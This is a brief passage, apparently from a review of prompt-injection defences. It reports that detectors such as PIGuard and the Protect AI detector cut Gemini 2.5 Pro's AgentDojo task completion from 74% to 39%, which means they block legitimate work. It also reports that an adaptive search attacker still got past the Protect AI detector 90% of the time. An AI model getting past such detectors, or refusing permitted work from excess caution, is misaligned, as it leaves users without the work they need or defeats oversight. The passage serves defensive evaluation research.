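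A robustness test may also miss the abilities that users need most. Nasr and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary AgentDojo tasks without a defence, but only 39% with PIGuard, the most resistant of the four detectors. Some of PIGuard's advantage may therefore come from blocking legitimate work. The Protect AI detector also reduced the completion rate to 39%, yet the search attacker still succeeded 90% of the time.
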